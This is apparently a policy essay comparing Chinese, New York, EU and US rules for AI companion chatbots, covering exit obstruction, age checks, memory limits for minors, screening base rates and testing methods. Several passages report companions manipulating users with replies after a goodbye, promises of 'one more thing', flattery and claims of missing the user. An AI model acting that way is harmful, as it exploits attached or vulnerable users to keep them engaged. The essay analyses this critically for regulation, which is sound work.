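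In China, a service must stop immediately when a user asks to end it, and the provider may not keep the person talking. This rule matches the experimental evidence more closely than the others do, because it targets the kind of replies De Freitas and colleagues tested, those sent after a user says goodbye.

New York's law might not cover the most effective of those replies, the promise to say one more thing. The promise is neither flattery nor clearly an emotional appeal, and the law bans maximising engagement only when engagement overrides safety guardrails. China's rule covers the promise more clearly, if a casual "bye" counts as a request to stop.

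American and European adults have weaker protection. Europeans can rely on general law, such as the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative practices. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's chatbot for the European consumer organisation BEUC, found such laws promising but limited in practice. Adults would lose almost nothing from a ban on obstructing users who want to leave, so its absence is the clearest gap between the law and the research.

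The KIDS Act would also stop companies from automatically activating or prominently displaying chatbots for minors on social networks, video platforms and games. Minors who see chatbots less often should form fewer bonds with them, though this is an inference.

### Sexual content and romance

Most of the state laws require companies to block sexually explicit content for minors, and S9051B bans it outright. The justification is child protection, which doesn't require evidence that the content increases attachment, and the existing evidence for that is only correlational.

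The argument is weaker when a government treats romance as the main source of dependence. In June 2026, the UK government announced plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, which they use as a confidant. The law firm CMS reports similar criticism that a ban on romantic or sexual products could miss general companion apps and user-created characters. Audience research gives these critics some support, since most of the parasocial bonds researchers have studied were not romantic.

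### Age checks and parental controls

Most of the 12 state laws apply their extra protections for minors when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires the same when the risk of access to sexually explicit features justifies it.

S9051B requires companies to treat every user in New York as a minor until an age check shows otherwise. A company may accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that preserves anonymity or does not require government identification, and it must delete the information afterwards. The KIDS Act would likewise apply by default until a provider had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's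 Digital Rulebook?*).

The KIDS Act would generally stop children under 13 from holding social media accounts, but it would let parents control access to AI companions instead of imposing a similar ban. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* describes a stricter position, which would set a minimum age of 16 for companions but allow access from 13 with parental consent.

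Parental control has limits. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most services' terms exclude children under 13. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

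The survey also found that 50% of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all young people surveyed. Galissaire cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

Bills in the U.S. Congress use the same tools. The GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures*, 2026) came out of committee in May. The CHATBOT Act would make providers require a family account for a user they know to be under 13, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would go further into design, with parental settings, safety by design and independent audits.

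An age check only determines which version of a companion a person gets, so it doesn't by itself make the companion safer. An isolated 19-year-old could pass the check and still get every feature that is restricted for minors.

### The memory dilemma

Under S9051B, a company may not use what a minor has said about their health, well-being or personal life if the minor said it more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. The 12-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions longer than 12 hours. The law does not define a session, and this rule has no exception for safety.

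Suppose a 15-year-old tells an AI companion that she is thinking about suicide, and it gives her a crisis line. The next day, in a new session, she asks for help writing a goodbye letter to her friends. The earlier conversation is good reason to treat the letter as a warning sign, but a system that cannot use that conversation may respond as if she were changing schools.

The problem extends beyond suicide. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier mention of the allergy to warn the child.

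S9051B expressly preserves New York's older companion law, which requires crisis protocols. A company could argue that recalling the girl's disclosure is part of its protocol, but it isn't clear that a court would agree. The risk of a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation gives cautious companies a reason not to recall such disclosures.

The KIDS Act handles this better because its default ban on reusing a minor's past conversations has an exception for safety. But the exception is hard to scope. Covering everything a child says about feeling sad would allow most of the memories that could deepen the bond, while covering only explicit statements about suicide would miss a child who has mentioned being beaten at home.

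Rules on crisis protocols can also conflict with limits on memory. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate when a user repeatedly shows signs of crisis, but a company that cannot use earlier conversations will struggle to notice when those signs recur on different days.

The case for restricting memory is mostly an inference, since the trials by Akbulut's and Kirk's teams found little effect on bonds within a month. The safety benefit of recall is also an inference, because these trials did not test whether recall prevents self-harm. But the possible harm is greater without a safety exception, because a suicidal child could be left without help, whereas an exception may make some bonds a little stronger.

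One solution would be to set separate rules for what the system may store and what the companion may say. A provider could keep a short safety record of suicidal thoughts, abuse and serious medical conditions. The record could trigger more careful replies or a referral, but the companion would not be allowed to tell a child that it had been worrying about her all day. Entries about a crisis could expire after some weeks. This would still create a very sensitive file on the child, so the law would also need to ban using it for advertising, training or personalisation.

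S9051B and Article 14 do not restrict memory settings for adults. This is one minors-only rule that may be about right, because the evidence that memory deepens bonds is weak and having to repeat everything is inconvenient.

### Why screening for vulnerable users is weak

China's dependence alerts require a provider to identify who is dependent. How far the provider can trust a flag depends on the share of flagged users who really are dependent:

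(*p* × *d*) ÷ [(*p* × *d*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*)]

Here *p* is the share of all users who are dependent, *d* is the share of dependent users the test detects, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. If 5% of users are dependent, and the test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other users, only about 30% of the people it flags are dependent.

The result depends heavily on how common dependence is:

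| Share of users who are dependent | Flagged correctly, per 1,000 | Flagged wrongly, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

On a service with 20 million users, 5% of them dependent, the same test would wrongly flag 1.9 million people and miss 200,000 who needed help. Flagging only people who test positive on a second test as well would reduce the false flags. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 77% of the people flagged would be dependent, but 18 of the 50 dependent people in every 1,000 users would be missed. The errors would probably not be independent, because a novelist who spends hours in role-play could look dependent both times.

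Screening for dependence may still be good enough to trigger a pop-up, which a wrongly flagged user can close, but it is not good enough to decide who gets protection from manipulative design. A rule against obstructing users who want to leave protects the dependent 5% without anyone having to identify them.

### Objections to the rules

Critics of rules for adults can fairly say that people are entitled to choose their own company, including artificial company. This is a good argument against banning warm companions for adults, but it doesn't justify replies that interfere with leaving, because a user who says goodbye has already chosen to go. Someone who respects adults' choices can therefore consistently support strict rules against such replies and only light regulation of a companion's personality.

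Isolated people could also lose a source of comfort. Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, who talks to an AI speaker that never gets impatient when she repeats a question. China's rules don't ban companions for adults, but three large platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended features for creating custom companions, including romantic partners and recreations of the dead. Companies facing a broad duty may find it easier to withdraw a feature than to make it safer.

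Losing a companion can hurt more than never having had one. S9051B gives companies until 1 January to change what minors' companions may do, but does not require them to notify those minors or make the changes gradually. Some teenagers could find that day that a companion they love now denies having any relationship with them. A better rule would apply the limits to new companions first, and require companies to provide warning and support before changing existing ones.

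The free-speech objection is strongest in the United States. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions looks particularly open to challenge because it restricts what the system may express. The law also affects adults, who may have to pass an age check to use the restricted features (Popular AI, 2026, *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. Rules about what a product does, such as whether it lets a user leave, would probably be easier to defend than rules about what it may say.

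Vague terms are a problem even without a constitutional challenge. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or prohibited flattery. New York's definition applies to a feature that produces a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected reply might be a violation. At the maximum penalty, a thousand violations would cost $25 million. Brinsa notes that California's newer law, SB 1119, instead generally requires "reasonable measures," along with risk assessments and independent audits.

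"Dependency" in the KIDS Act is harder still, because a provider would have to predict it before release. Roeingh observes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Lawmakers could keep dependence as the harm they want to prevent but write the duties around behaviour that a tester can observe, such as a companion claiming to miss the user. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring, accessibility and coding tools. Duties based on observable behaviour would answer part of that objection, because a rule against saying "I'll be lonely" would have little effect on a coding assistant that never says it.

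### What a regulator could measure

Several of the proposals already call for assessments. The KIDS Act would require one before release and continued monitoring afterwards. Goutbeek, a fellow at the European Policy Centre, proposes independent design ratings for companions (2026), modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes the scores. Testers could assess most of the features above with existing methods or ones that would be simple to build.

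| What to measure | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing exit | Simulated users say goodbye several hundred times | Time between a goodbye and the end of the session |
| Simulated relationship | Long conversations with users who become steadily more attached, scored by several judges | The same scoring on a random sample of real conversations, with identities removed |
| Memory | A tester mentions a favourite song and a suicidal thought, then returns the next day | Audits of which stored information reaches each reply |
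| Crisis response | A tester discloses suicidal thoughts early and very late in a conversation | Share of disclosures that lead to a referral |
| Age checks | Test accounts for adults and minors of known age | Error rates for each age group |
| Dependence | Short trials can detect only early signs | Repeated surveys on control, distress without the app, and time with other people |

A pass mark has to allow for chance, because a companion that gives no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5%. Testers would need about 300 goodbyes without a manipulative reply to put the rate below 1%. They would also need to repeat the test after every update, because a company can quickly change a companion's behaviour.

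Only evidence from after release can show whether a feature makes people dependent. A regulator could require large companies to switch off a suspect feature for a random group of users and survey them months later, alongside others who still had it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dependence from 5% to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 people in each group. Such a study would be several times larger than any trial so far, but small for a service with millions of users. New users would be the best participants, since they would not lose a feature they already loved.

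The new laws could provide further evidence. Nine states' laws take effect during 2027, so researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in states without one, if they start measuring before the rules change. They could also compare New Yorkers just under 18 with those just over.

The KIDS Act exempts micro and small enterprises from its monitoring duty, which would limit this evidence in Europe. The EU classifies these enterprises mainly by staff and revenue, so a companion app with a few dozen employees could be exempt even if it has a very large number of users.
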